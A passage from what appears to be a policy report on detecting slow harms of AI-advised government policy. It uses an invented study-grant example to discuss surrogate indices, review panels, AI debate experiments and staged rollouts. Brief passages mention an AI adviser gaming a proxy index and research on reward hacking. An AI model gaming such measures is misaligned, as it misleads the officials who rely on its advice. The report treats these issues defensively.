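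Netflix has published one of the largest comparisons. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 200 past tests of its recommendation system to compare an index based on the first 14 days with the measured effect after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. In none of the tests would following the index have meant launching a change that turned out to be significantly harmful.

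The 95% agreement overstates how well the index predicts, because about 79% of the 63-day results showed no clear effect in either direction. A rule that always predicted "no clear effect" would have agreed with those results 79% of the time. The index identified 65% of the changes that were clearly beneficial after 63 days, and 79% of the changes it recommended were clearly beneficial. This accuracy is useful for a company that can run another test next week, but a ministry may get only one attempt at a national grant in a generation.

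Sigerson and colleagues found that reversals were concentrated in a few areas: changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive attempts to make money from players of online games, and pricing. Several of their examples come from content quality:

- Facebook sent some users only the notifications most relevant to them. They spent less time on the site at first, but after a year they spent more than other users.
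- In another Facebook test, a random group of users got a feed with fewer safeguards against clickbait and other low-quality posts. They were more active after a month and less active after two years.
- YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but it had recovered and was above the comparison group's after three months.

These cases are more like slow harms than the typical test is. People willingly click on poor content, so the early figures look good, but some of those people eventually stop coming back. Reversals may be rare across all product changes and still be fairly common among changes of this kind, so the overall rate should do little to reassure an evaluator of the study grant.

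Effects can also grow a great deal without changing direction. For 21 months, Pandora, an internet radio service, varied how many advertisements listeners heard. The effects after a year could be more than twice as large as those after two months. When researchers estimated the long-term effects from ordinary listening data instead of the experiment, their estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

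In all this evidence, the "long run" lasts between two months and about two years. Over that time the users are the same people, the product is much the same, and someone who left can come back. None of this holds for a policy whose full effects take three generations to appear. The most useful lesson from the platforms may be that even companies with thousands of experiments still need long ones. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, either for building an index or for checking it.

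### Correcting for hidden common causes

When something unmeasured affects both the proxies and the outcome, the older records can be badly misleading. *Combining Experimental and Observational Data to Estimate Treatment Effects* (Athey, Chetty and Imbens, 2020) compares a Tennessee trial of small classes with school records from New York. In the trial, small classes raised third-grade test scores by 0.18 on the paper's scale. In New York, pupils in small classes scored 0.09 lower than other pupils in third grade and 0.18 lower in eighth grade. One explanation is that New York put struggling pupils into smaller classes.

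Using the gap between the two third-grade results to correct the eighth-grade one makes the estimated effect of small classes positive. This works only if the same thing distorts both the early and late results. The older records must also show who received the treatment, so the ministry could use the method only if it had given similar grants before.

Three papers from 2026 relax the assumptions in other ways, each with its own requirements.

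*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) deals with a hidden trait, such as ability or motivation, by using two indirect measures of it. The first, such as a test score from before the programme, must appear in both datasets and be unaffected by the programme. The second, such as a later survey of job-search confidence, is needed only in the older records and must have no effect of its own on the outcome. For the study grant, the hidden trait might be how much a woman wants children. The ministry would need a survey question that women answered before they were offered the grant, and that women now past forty-five had also answered.

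Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, consider proxies that are all rough measures of one underlying state. In their simplest case, with k proxies, the index recovers this share of the true effect:

share recovered = k × signal ÷ (k × signal + noise)

Here signal is how much the underlying state varies between people, and noise is how much random error each proxy contains. If the two are equal, one proxy recovers half the effect and nine recover 90%. This assumes the policy works only through the underlying state. Nine measures of career success would make the ministry more confident in its prediction of 0.06 more children.

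Kawato (2026), in *What Should an Experiment Measure?*, considers how to design the trial when the older records contain only a rough measure, such as a routine school test. The trial should give the same test, scored in the same way, and also assess ability in more detail. The detailed assessment should capture everything about ability that affects both who gets the treatment and how they do later, but it should not use more categories than the routine test can distinguish. This method, too, requires older records that show who was treated.

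Kawato illustrates the method with data from Job Corps, an American job-training programme, but one of the required assumptions was false for those data. Without it, the possible effects included both gains and losses. Kawato could rule out a loss only by adding another assumption, that average fourth-year earnings don't fall as third-year earnings rise. That is reasonable for earnings, but an equally safe assumption about births is harder to find.

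Bibaut and colleagues at Netflix use many past experiments. Because each experiment changed the early measurements at random, researchers can combine them to estimate how those measurements affect the later outcome, even when a hidden trait influences both. The method can also allow for some effects that bypass the main proxies, if other early measurements reflect them well enough. However, it requires many experiments with known long-run outcomes, and no ministry has a large collection of randomised grants whose participants have been followed to age forty-five.

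Better data can therefore reduce the problem of hidden common causes, but an unmeasured direct effect is harder to address. Hung and Chen state that it can't be estimated when the policy and the long-run outcome never appear in the same data, and their method has to assume there is none.

### Choosing proxies for slow harms

The ministry can reduce the danger by measuring the ways the policy might cause harm. It should start from possible explanations for a fall in births, not from the figures it already collects. For the study grant, these would include how long people study, what kind of home they live in, how far they live from their parents and whether they have a partner. The table shows what happens when the index includes two of these as well as earnings. The figures are invented and consistent with the earlier ones.

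| Proxy, five years after the offer | Effect of the grant | Relation with completed fertility in older records | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 6% higher | 0.01 more children per 1% | +0.06 |
| Years of study | 2 more | 0.06 fewer children per year | −0.12 |
| Living in a small city flat | 40 percentage points more common | 0.60 fewer children for those who do | −0.24 |
| Predicted effect per taker | | | −0.30 |

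The index now has the right sign and size, 22 years before the first cohort's completed fertility is known. Real figures would be harder to interpret. For example, women who want few children may choose small flats, so the 0.60 could overstate the effect of the flat itself. But even with a rough version of this table, the ministry would see that relying on earnings alone gave the wrong answer.

Satisfaction was a poor guide in the Cambridge-Somerville study, and it doesn't measure any of these mechanisms. The things a taker enjoys about city life at twenty-three may later make it hard to have a second child.

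The measurements should also cover people outside the programme. Suppose the grant brings so many students into the cities that rents rise, and people who refused it have 0.05 fewer children as a result. A trial that compares takers with refusers would show a difference of 0.25 children instead of 0.30, and the ministry would estimate that completed fertility falls by 0.125. The true fall is 0.175, because both halves of the cohort are affected. As with pensions, only a comparison of whole regions would detect this, using rents and births for all residents.

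Before relying on an index, evaluators should test it on programmes that researchers have already followed for decades. They can hide the late results, as Bernard and colleagues did, and see whether the index predicts them. The set should include programmes that ended badly, such as Tennessee's pre-kindergarten, because an index tested only on successful programmes may just predict success every time. The programmes should also resemble the new one. Participants in the platform workshop warned that an index built from tests of notifications could be very misleading about changes to ranking. A few correct predictions are weak evidence, because an index that gets the direction right for ten programmes out of ten could still be wrong about a quarter of the time.

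An index can also stop predicting long-run effects once people try to raise it. One workshop participant described how a team might notice that users who are active after seven days tend to stay, and then send everyone a notification on the seventh day. Activity on that day would rise, but it would no longer predict who stays. An AI adviser could raise an index in much the same way, without intending to deceive, if the ministry asks it to revise a proposal until the index improves. The ministry should therefore keep some measurements out of the index and use them only to check the final version.

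Evaluators can discover that an index is missing something before the full 27 years have passed. When the cohort is thirty, twelve years after the offer, they can compare takers and non-takers who had the same earnings, years of study and housing at twenty-three. If the takers have noticeably fewer children, the grant is affecting births in some way that the proxies don't capture. The comparison can't show whether the missing births are lost or only delayed, but it would give the ministry a reason to investigate fifteen years before the final figures are available.

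## Who reviews the advice before it is adopted

By this point the ministry may have a backtest score, an audit of its adviser and a range of simulated outcomes. Someone with the power to reject the study grant still has to weigh this evidence before the first students enrol. The government can ask human experts, AI systems that argue against the advice, or people appointed to speak for later generations to review the advice. Each has weaknesses, so the government will probably need a mixture.

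### A panel of people

Gilbert has more than once watched four men from the same school write a policy overnight in Downing Street, to be announced in the morning. When such policies fail, Gilbert says, it is almost always because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed the flaws, especially of the people who had to deliver them. With an AI adviser, the same four men could produce a well-referenced memo by midnight that looked much more like the product of a proper process.

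The possible harm should determine who sits on the panel. For the study grant, a demographer can judge whether postponed births are likely to happen later. A housing economist can estimate what extra students do to rents, and a sociologist of the family may know how much young parents rely on grandmothers. The panel also needs someone who runs student admissions and a historian who knows how earlier schemes turned out.

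The evidence for including historians is thin. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop at which 12 business leaders, former politicians and other experts imagined a good future in 2045 and worked out how society had got there. The organisers gave participants case studies from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and thought these made the discussion more imaginative and more realistic, but they didn't run a workshop without the case studies for comparison.

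The sponsoring ministry shouldn't choose the panel, because it usually wants the policy to go ahead. An independent review also has to come early enough to affect the decision. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned in 2016 that the payment model in Britain's probation reform could not work, but the justice ministry had launched the reform two years earlier, without a pilot. It would be better for parliament or the national audit office to appoint and pay the panel, and for the panel to publish its findings before the minister decides. The minister could still overrule the panel, but would have to answer each objection in writing.

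Reviewers can also be too ready to believe the system. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people hard questions that an older model, GPT-4, answered correctly 75% of the time. Reading arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. A reviewer who reads the memo and looks up its references may therefore trust it more without good reason. Reviewers should write down what they expect the policy to do before they see the memo, so the panel can tell how much the memo changed their minds.

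Panel members may also fail to share what they know. The demographer may know that women who postpone births rarely catch up completely, and the economist may know that landlords will convert family flats into student rooms, but neither fact is alarming without the other. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested an AI facilitator on 138 three-person groups choosing a job candidate, with each member holding some private information. The AI summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate. It didn't have the right answer, but the share of groups agreeing on the best candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) used a similar task with 281 groups and found that an AI facilitator got people to share more information but didn't significantly improve their decisions. Human facilitators didn't improve them either.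 A ministry could try a facilitator, but asking each expert for a written list of relevant facts before the meeting is cheaper.

### What officials must be able to do without the system

Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models in policymaking*, set out five principles:

- control: officials choose what to use the model for and can still do the work without it;
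- rigour: they treat its output as unverified until they have checked it against original sources;
- accountability: a named person answers for each decision;
- fairness: they look for groups and views that the model under-represents;
- transparency: they disclose how they used it, in more detail when it contributed to the substance.

The first principle is the most important for slow harms, because a ministry that has let its analysts go can't review anything. A ministry can easily say it follows this principle, but that is hard to verify, so it should run a test. Once a year, it could give two analysts a recent recommendation and a week to review it without the AI system. They would have to find the main studies, recalculate the effect on completed fertility, and explain to a minister whether to accept the advice. If they can't, the ministry depends on the system, regardless of its rules.

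The principles barely address a policy's effects over decades. Fourie and colleagues treat policymaking as collecting, interpreting and combining information and then drafting a policy. The long-term risks they discuss are that officials lose skills and come to depend on their suppliers. A memo could meet all five principles and still recommend the study grant. Officials can check a statement about present earnings against its source, but they have no source for births ninety years from now. The named person will probably have retired before the first cohort turns forty-five, so an office has to be responsible as well. People not yet born are missing both from the model's training data and from every source that an official might use to correct the model.

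### AI critics and debate

A second AI system can argue against the recommendation. In the simplest version, it gives its strongest objection and cites evidence that a person can check. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a fuller version called *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that honest arguments would tend to win.

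For the study grant, a debate might go as follows:

1. The panel writes a claim that is either true or false, such as "the grant will lower completed fertility by less than 0.1".
2. Each judge records an answer and a level of confidence.
3. One system argues that the claim is true and the other that it is false. They write their opening statements at the same time, so that neither can respond to the other yet.
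4. They reply to each other for a fixed number of rounds, citing evidence.
5. Each judge answers again, alone.

Two papers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for an answer that is right about half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. The table shows how often people chose the correct answer from two options.

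| Experiment | Before and after consultancy | Before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% to 60.0% | 63.2% to 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% to 48.8% | 41.3% to 57.6% |

Consultancy, which resembles a minister questioning a single AI adviser, didn't help in either experiment and could also do harm. When Rahman and colleagues' consultant argued for a wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, about half of them changed their minds.

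Debate did better, but its 57.6% accuracy is not far above a coin toss. Combining several judges' answers, giving more weight to the more confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Group discussion of the debate added nothing. This is consistent with the advice to share facts, because Carro and colleagues' judges had all read the same debate and had little private information to share. A panel should probably exchange facts first and then vote privately.

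The government shouldn't replace the human judges with AI ones on this evidence. Debate made one AI judge significantly more accurate, made a small open model much less accurate, and had no clear effect on most of the others. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. When all the judges were copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a correct view than to correct a wrong one.

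A single critique may be enough, without a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had AI judges assess solutions to programming and logic problems. A critic helped the judges in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The first critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. The result is tentative because it rests on only five pairings, but a ministry can apply it by disguising past cases and testing whether the critic finds harms that the ministry's reviewers miss.

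### Why a ninety-year question is harder

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer. Rahman and colleagues also chose claims that experts had already checked and left out those whose truth was likely to change over time, so the study-grant claim would have met neither criterion.

This makes the debate itself harder, as well as harder to score. A debater who misquotes a study is easy to catch. But if the argument depends on whether today's eighteen-year-olds will have children later than their mothers or not at all, neither side can point to a fact that settles it, and the more persuasive one may win. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used subjective questions, so it could not calculate the judges' accuracy. Its main finding was that AI debaters are more persuasive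 when they agree with their assigned side. This is worrying here because, if both systems lean towards small families, the one arguing for the grant will probably be more persuasive.

Training systems to debate doesn't yet solve this. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that debate training made models less likely to get high scores from an AI judge for bad answers. But the researchers trained the models on mathematics problems with known answers, and say they hope the method will also work on tasks that are harder to check.

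Both debaters may also share a blind spot, as an adviser and its simulator can, so the panel itself should write the claim, using the harm statement.

Debate seems more useful for finding out what the disagreement depends on than for picking a winner. The panel could ask both systems what evidence available within a year would most change their forecasts. If both name the birth histories of women who moved to cities in the 1990s, an official can check them.

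### People who speak for later generations

The panel members and the voters to whom the minister answers all belong to the present generation. In *Cooperating with the Future* (2014), Oliver Hauser and three colleagues used a game to study how this affects decisions. Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next group of five; otherwise, every later group gets nothing.

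When players decided individually, they almost always exhausted the pool, although most of them took only a sustainable amount. For example, if four players take 10 each and the fifth takes 20, the total of 60 exhausts the pool. When the players instead voted and each received the median of the five votes, the pool consistently survived.

Median voting lets a restrained majority overrule greedy players. Suppose 30% of people would take 20 units and the rest would take 10. A group of five has no greedy players only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but it has at least three restrained players 84% of the time, which is enough to set the median at 10. Voting also reassured players who were willing to hold back as long as others did, but it worked only when the result bound everyone.

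The players knew the exact limit, whereas nobody taking the study grant knows that anything is at stake. A later study by Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2024) found that voting still worked when the limit was ambiguous, which is encouraging. But a vote can protect later generations only if most voters want to protect them and have been told about the danger.

Wales has tried to give later generations a permanent voice. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising those of future generations, and to work towards seven goals, one of which includes a thriving Welsh language. *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), from the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, explains that ministers must publish a report on future trends within a year of each Welsh election. The Commissioner advises public bodies and can formally review their work,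 though Commissioners have used this power only twice. A body under review must provide evidence and respond to recommendations, but doesn't have to follow them.

*Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review by the Welsh parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee, found mixed results after ten years of the Well-being of Future Generations Act. The Auditor General told public bodies that the Act was influencing long-term planning but not producing the intended system-wide change. Nobody has successfully used it to challenge a decision. An economist told the committee that the Future Generations Commissioner has £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. Some witnesses described organisations that use the Act's language but carry on as before.

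The Act's effects are hard to measure. The Commissioner's *Future Generations Report 2025* credits it with helping to bring about ambitious transport policies and a new school curriculum. In 2019, for example, the first minister cancelled a motorway near Newport that the first Commissioner had opposed, but he cited its cost and environmental damage, and might have cancelled it even without the Act.

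The committee wants the Commissioner to be able to start legal challenges, and wants parliament, not ministers, to appoint and fund the post. It did not recommend much stronger enforcement. Israel once had a Commissioner for Future Generations who could delay legislation, and the post lasted a single term. Researchers who gave evidence to the committee saw this as a warning about giving a commissioner too much power.

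Finland assigns this review to members of parliament. Its Committee for the Future, founded in 1993 and permanent since 2000, has 17 members from across the parties. It responds to a government report on the future in each parliamentary term and studies the effects of new technology, but it rarely handles bills, so it has little direct control over policy. Finland's total fertility rate fell from 1.87 in 2010 to about 1.25 in 2024, which surprised many demographers. The committee had no power over births and isn't to blame for the decline, but a country can have a respected forum for long-term thinking and still fail to foresee a large demographic change.

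In Japan, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues developed Future Design, in which some participants speak as people living in the future. In the town of Yahaba in 2015, one group of residents discussed local policy as themselves, another discussed it as residents of 2060, and the two groups then negotiated. The 2060 group tended to favour more demanding plans with later benefits. In a laboratory version by Kamijo and colleagues (2017), groups of three chose between a larger payment for themselves and an option that left more for the next group. About 28% of ordinary groups chose to leave more, compared with 60% of groups in which one member represented future people.

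This is a large effect for such an easy change, although the stakes were small. The main weakness is that participants have to imagine what later people want, and will probably give them today's values. The organisers' description of the future could also decide the result. Someone asked to speak from "a lonely, ageing country" will oppose the study grant, while someone speaking from "a quiet, prosperous one" may defend it. The panel should show participants the simulated figures with and without the grant, and leave out adjectives like these.

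Hauser considers three roles for AI in dilemmas between generations. An AI system can take part as another player, but no study he reviewed found that this raised cooperation above the level people reach among themselves. It can also design the rules. In one experiment, an AI system's rules for sharing a common resource sustained it better than human-designed rules did, though only within one generation. Finally, it can mediate, for example between old and young people who disagree about public investment. Mediation seems the safest role for a ministry to use, because people still make the agreement. But a mediator can only reconcile people who are present, so somebody still has to represent those born later.

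### What the law requires

The high-risk uses listed in the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits or who gets a place in education, but not advising ministers on policy. A system that selected students for the grant could therefore face strict requirements, while the system that recommended creating it would not.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models also have to assess "systemic risks", which include foreseeable harm to society as a whole. Bad advice from one model might count as a systemic risk if twenty governments took it. But the developer won't know about a particular country's study grant.

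Other laws and rules apply to the policy, whoever drafted it. Some already require officials to consider long-run effects, but they leave large gaps:

- EU law requires environmental assessments of certain public plans, covering long-term effects and effects on population. It applies mainly to fields such as transport, energy and land use, so an education grant would normally escape.
- German federal ministries must describe the long-term effects of the laws they draft. This would cover the study grant if it needed a law, but a ministry could comply with a paragraph on long-term earnings.
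- Britain's Family Test, introduced in 2014, asks officials how a policy might affect the formation of families. This is almost exactly the question the study grant needs, but it is guidance and not a legal duty.
- The 2022 edition of the Green Book, Britain's guide to appraising public spending, sets a discount rate that starts at 3.5% and falls after 30 years. A loss of 100 in ninety years counts as about 6.5.

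The Welsh Act comes closest to a general duty. A legal scholar told the Senedd committee that courts could probably review whether a public body had taken the long term into account. But they would review only the procedure, and a body could follow it correctly and still choose a harmful policy. A government that wants every major proposal checked for slow harms will probably have to write its own rule.

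### Doing nothing needs a statement too

A critic could object that this review favours the status quo. Reviewers get blamed for policies they approved, but rarely for ones they stopped. Each year of delay also means 50,000 young people miss a 6% rise in earnings. Existing policies can also cause slow harms. South Korea's family-planning programme was the status quo in 1988, and a panel that reviewed only new proposals would never have looked at it.

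This objection is largely right, and the harm statement makes the problem worse. It measures harm against the country without the grant, so doing nothing counts as harmless by definition. The ministry should fill in the same statement for inaction and compare both options with a fixed baseline, such as the present 100,000 births a year.

| | With the grant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Takers' earnings after five years | 6% higher | no change |
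| Completed fertility | 1.65 | 1.80 |
| Births a year after three generations | 48,500 | 63,000 |
| Fall from today's births | 51,500 | 37,000 |
| Hard to reverse | smaller generations | smaller generations, and careers that people never started |

The grant still looks worse for births, but reviewers who see both columns might reasonably advise the ministry to focus more on the fall in births that would happen even without the grant.

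The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested another check, the *reversal test*, in 2006. If reviewers reject a change, they should ask whether they would support the opposite change. If the country already had the grant, would they take 6% of earnings away from half of young people to raise fertility by 0.15? If they would reject that too, they need to explain why the present arrangement is the best one. They may have a good answer, since people plan their lives around existing benefits, but they should write it down. The panel also needs a deadline, perhaps six months, so that nobody can block a proposal by continuing to study it.

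### The review record

The panel can publish its conclusions on one page before the minister decides. The entries below are invented, like the rest of the example, and are based on results from the earlier tests.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question put to the adviser | How can we raise young people's earnings? The ministry did not ask about births. |
| Proposal | A voluntary grant for long courses in big cities, open to everyone at eighteen. |
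| Reviewers | Seven people, with their fields and their stated views on family size. Parliament appointed and paid them. |
| Views before reading the memo | Five expected fewer births and two expected no effect. |
| Tests of the adviser | It flagged 9 of 20 harmful past cases in disguise, and chose the fertility-lowering option in 42 of 60 balanced decisions. |
| Simulated effect | Births 0–36% below the baseline after three generations. The fall reaches the harm threshold if takers have 0.2 fewer children each. |
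| Best objection from the AI critic | City flats are too small for a second child. Officials checked this against housing and birth records and found partial support. |
| Work done without AI | Two analysts traced the main studies and recalculated the effect on fertility. |
| Doing nothing | Births fall by 37% over three generations anyway, and young people miss a 6% rise in earnings. |
| Alternative | A grant for shorter courses anywhere raises earnings by 3% and lowers fertility by at most 0.05 in the models tried. |
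| Dissent | One reviewer would adopt the original grant, because the gain in earnings is well supported and the loss of births is not. |
| Recommendation | Reject the original grant. Offer the shorter-course version first in regions chosen by lot. |
| Minister's reply | A written answer to each objection, and the name of the office that will keep this record after the minister has left. |

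## Watching a policy after it is adopted

Suppose the minister overrules the panel and adopts the original study grant, but wants to know whether completed fertility falls. The ministry has six things to arrange before the first payment:

1. Introduce the grant in stages, by lot where possible.
2. Keep a comparison group without it.
3. Write down what to measure and which results would stop the grant.
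4. Name the office that must act on those results.
5. Set a date on which the grant ends unless parliament renews it.
6. Store the adviser's advice, the requests and the model version.

Most of these are hard or impossible to add later. Once everyone has had the offer, for example, the ministry can't create a comparison group.

### A reform without a pilot

The Ministry of Justice skipped the first two steps in the probation reform that Gilbert describes. The National Audit Office's *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2019) confirms that the ministry never tested how the new system would work in practice. It abandoned pilots in the community and ended two in prisons early, partly because ministers wanted to press on with the contracts.

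Hansard's *Privatised Probation System* (2019) records that the justice minister Rory Stewart defended the reform in parliament by pointing to an earlier pilot in Peterborough, which had paid outside providers to reduce reoffending among prisoners serving short sentences. Those prisoners could refuse the help, but the national reform made supervision compulsory for people leaving prison after short sentences. The number of people sent back to prison for breaking the conditions of their supervision rose by 47% in under four years, which a pilot of voluntary support couldn't have revealed.

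The results came too late to guide the reform. The companies took over in February 2015. In July 2018 the ministry announced that it would end their contracts early because services were poor and several companies were at risk of bankruptcy. Even the auditors, writing in 2019, had reoffending figures only up to March 2017.

The audit also corrects some of the best-known figures. The total number of reoffences fell by about 33,800 between 2011 and early 2017, contrary to Gilbert's claim that a 22% rise in offences per reoffender outweighed a small fall in the share of people who reoffended. More than half of the 22% rise came before the companies took over, and the National Audit Office links it to a growing share of very prolific offenders. Ending the contracts early cost at least £171 million, not £467 million. The rest of the £467 million went on earlier changes to keep the companies going.

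The auditors still judged the reform poor value for money, but nobody can say whether it raised or lowered reoffending. The ministry had divided England and Wales into 21 areas. If it had started the reform in ten of them, chosen at random, the other eleven would have shown how reoffending was changing without it.

The ministry could also have set up an early warning. It had tested its plans against a 2% fall in the companies' workload, but within two years the workload was 16–48% lower than expected. A rule to pause if the workload was 10% below expectations in the first ten areas might have stopped the ministry from extending the reform to the rest.

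### Starting in some districts

Suppose the country in the study-grant example has 40 districts, and 1,250 young women turn eighteen in each district every year. The ministry draws lots to choose 20 districts that will start the grants immediately, while the other 20 wait five years.

The ministry offers the grant only at eighteen, so women who reach that age in a waiting district never get it. Researchers can compare them with women of the same age in early districts for the rest of the women's lives. A five-year wait gives researchers five cohorts to compare, and no district has to go without the grant for 27 years.

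However, a short wait does little to limit the harm. Each full cohort has 7,500 fewer children, so 27 cohorts would have about 200,000 fewer. A five-year wait in half the districts would prevent fewer than 20,000 of those losses before the first cohort turned forty-five. The women in the comparison group would also spend their late twenties and thirties in a housing market that the grant had changed.

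The ministry could reduce both problems by delaying the policy in ten of the waiting districts until the first cohort is thirty-five. That is a long time to withhold a benefit, so the ministry needs a good reason.

### How many women to follow

The size of a trial depends on how much family size varies and how small a difference the ministry wants to detect:

women per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

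Here s is the standard deviation of family size and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. If s is 1.2 children and d is 0.3, the trial needs about 250 women per group.

That would be enough if everyone accepted the grant, but only half do. The ministry has to compare all the women who were offered the grant with all those who weren't, rather than those who accept with those who refuse, because women who want few children may be more likely to accept. This halves the expected difference to 0.15, which quadruples the number of women needed.

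| Difference to detect | Women per group |
|---|---|
| 0.3, if every woman accepts | 250 |
| 0.15, if half accept | 1,000 |
| 0.1, the threshold in the harm statement | 2,260 |

If researchers expect to lose touch with 30% of the women, they need to start with about 1,430 per group to finish with 1,000.

A ministry also needs data on more women to show that the grant is safe than to detect a large harm. With 1,000 women per group, the margin of error is about 0.105 children either way, so even if the two groups had the same average, the ministry couldn't quite rule out a fall of 0.1.

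These are small numbers for a country where 50,000 women turn eighteen each year, especially if it has a good birth register. Time is a harder problem, because the final figure takes 27 years. A good estimate would be available after about 22, since few women have children after forty. Researchers can use proxies in the meantime, with the risks already described.

### Why compare whole districts

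A lottery among individuals would miss the grant's effects on people who never receive it, such as higher rents, because these reach the comparison group too. Researchers can include them by comparing districts that have the grant with districts that don't.

This takes many more women. People in the same district share schools, housing and customs, so 1,250 women from one district provide less information than 1,250 from all over the country. Statisticians multiply the size of each group by

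1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of women per district and r is the share of the variation in family size that lies between districts. If r is 1%, the multiplier is about 13.5. Each group then needs about 13,500 women, or 11 districts, to detect a difference of 0.15.

Adding more women within each district hardly helps. When r is 1%, a district can't count for more than 100 independent women, so each group needs at least ten districts. A country with six large regions couldn't run this trial, although comparing each region with its own past birth rates would help somewhat.

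Another difficulty is that the study grant causes people to move. If students from early districts push up rents in the capital, young people who move there from waiting districts will pay more too. The ministry could use larger districts, each containing a city and the towns its students come from, but there would be fewer of them. It should also base eligibility on where people lived before the draw, so that families can't move to get the grant.

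Even a perfect comparison of districts would miss the effect on pensions, because the whole country shares one pension system. The ministry still has to rely on simulation and comparisons with other countries to estimate that effect.

### Thresholds that someone must act on

The ministry can set thresholds before the latest possible date by working out the gap between the groups to expect at each age under each explanation. The gap should close as women get older if they are only postponing births, but stay open if they are having fewer children. The gaps below are invented.

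| Age of first cohort | Gap if births are postponed | Gap if births are lost | Action if the gap is above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.15 | 0.17 | No more districts join |
| 35 | 0.06 | 0.16 | No new grants unless parliament votes to continue |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.15 | The grant ends |

When the first cohort is thirty, the gap is above 0.1 under both explanations, so that result justifies only a pause. At thirty-five the two explanations give clearly different results, and the ministry has a reason to stop ten years before the cohort turns forty-five.

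Three checks also give more chances of a false alarm than one, so medical trials often require stronger evidence to stop at the early checks.

The ministry that runs the grant shouldn't decide whether the grant has crossed a threshold. The national statistics office could calculate and publish the gap, and the law could then close the grant to new applicants within six months unless parliament voted otherwise. If the law only required the ministry to "consider" the result, officials could put off acting for years. South Korea, which had no such rule, kept its population programme for thirteen years after fertility reached replacement level.

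An expiry date protects against harms that nobody thought to measure. Year 17 would be a sensible expiry date for the study grant, because parliament would by then have the figures for women aged thirty-five. With an earlier date, parliament would have to vote with little evidence, and would probably base its decision on the 6% rise in earnings.

Expiry dates are a weak safeguard if renewal becomes routine. The US Congress granted temporary surveillance powers in 2001 and renewed them repeatedly before they lapsed in 2020. The law should therefore allow a vote on renewal only after the statistics office has published the comparison between districts.

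### Tokyo's rise in births

Even a welcome change in births is hard to interpret without a comparison group, as Tokyo's example shows. In September 2024, the city's government launched TOKYO Enmusubi, an app that uses AI to match single people who want to marry. Sim (2026), in *Tokyo reverses baby bust with AI matchmaking and generous subsidies*, treats the city's recent rise in births as early vindication of Governor Yuriko Koike's "children first" policies, which include the app.

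In the first half of 2026, Tokyo had 1,864 more births to Japanese nationals than a year earlier, a rise of 4.7%, while the other 46 prefectures together had 485 fewer. These figures come from 日本時事新聞's *1〜6月の出生数32万458人、前年同期を1379人上回る* (2026), a Japanese news report on health ministry data.

But the app can't account for much of the rise. By the end of June, 265 couples who met on it had married, according to ARY News' *AI helps hundreds of Japanese wedding* (2026). Even if every couple had a baby in those six months, and none would have done so otherwise, those babies would make up only 14% of Tokyo's increase. The true share is probably far smaller, because many couples had only recently married and some people would have found a partner anyway.

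Several other things changed at about the same time:

- Tokyo was also subsidising childcare, fertility treatment and pain relief in childbirth.
- Young people kept moving to the city.
- Marriages across Japan rose in 2024 and 2025, after a post-war low in 2023. Xinhua's *Births to Japanese nationals rise for 1st time in 11 years* (2026) partly attributes the national rise in births to this.
- The large cohorts born in the 1990s were reaching their thirties, as 子不语 (2026), in *出生人口连跌10年，这个东亚国家，要触底反弹了？*, points out. South Korea, which had a similar bulge, saw births rise by 15.4% in the same six months.

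The national rise is also small and uneven. Births were higher than a year earlier in three of the six months and lower in the other three, so experts quoted in CNA's *Japan is spending billions to encourage people to have babies* (2026) think it is too early to credit government policies. Tokyo's subsidies may well have helped, but the birth figures can't separate their effect from that of other factors.

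Tokyo could test at least its matchmaking cheaply. According to News On Japan's *Tokyo Spends Big on Matchmaking*, the city's dating events often attract more applicants than places, but it can't systematically track what happens to participants afterwards. If it drew lots for places and, two years later, asked all the applicants whether they had married, those who didn't get a place would form a comparison group. Instead, it more than doubled its annual matchmaking budget, to about 700 million yen, without knowing how many marriages the events had produced.

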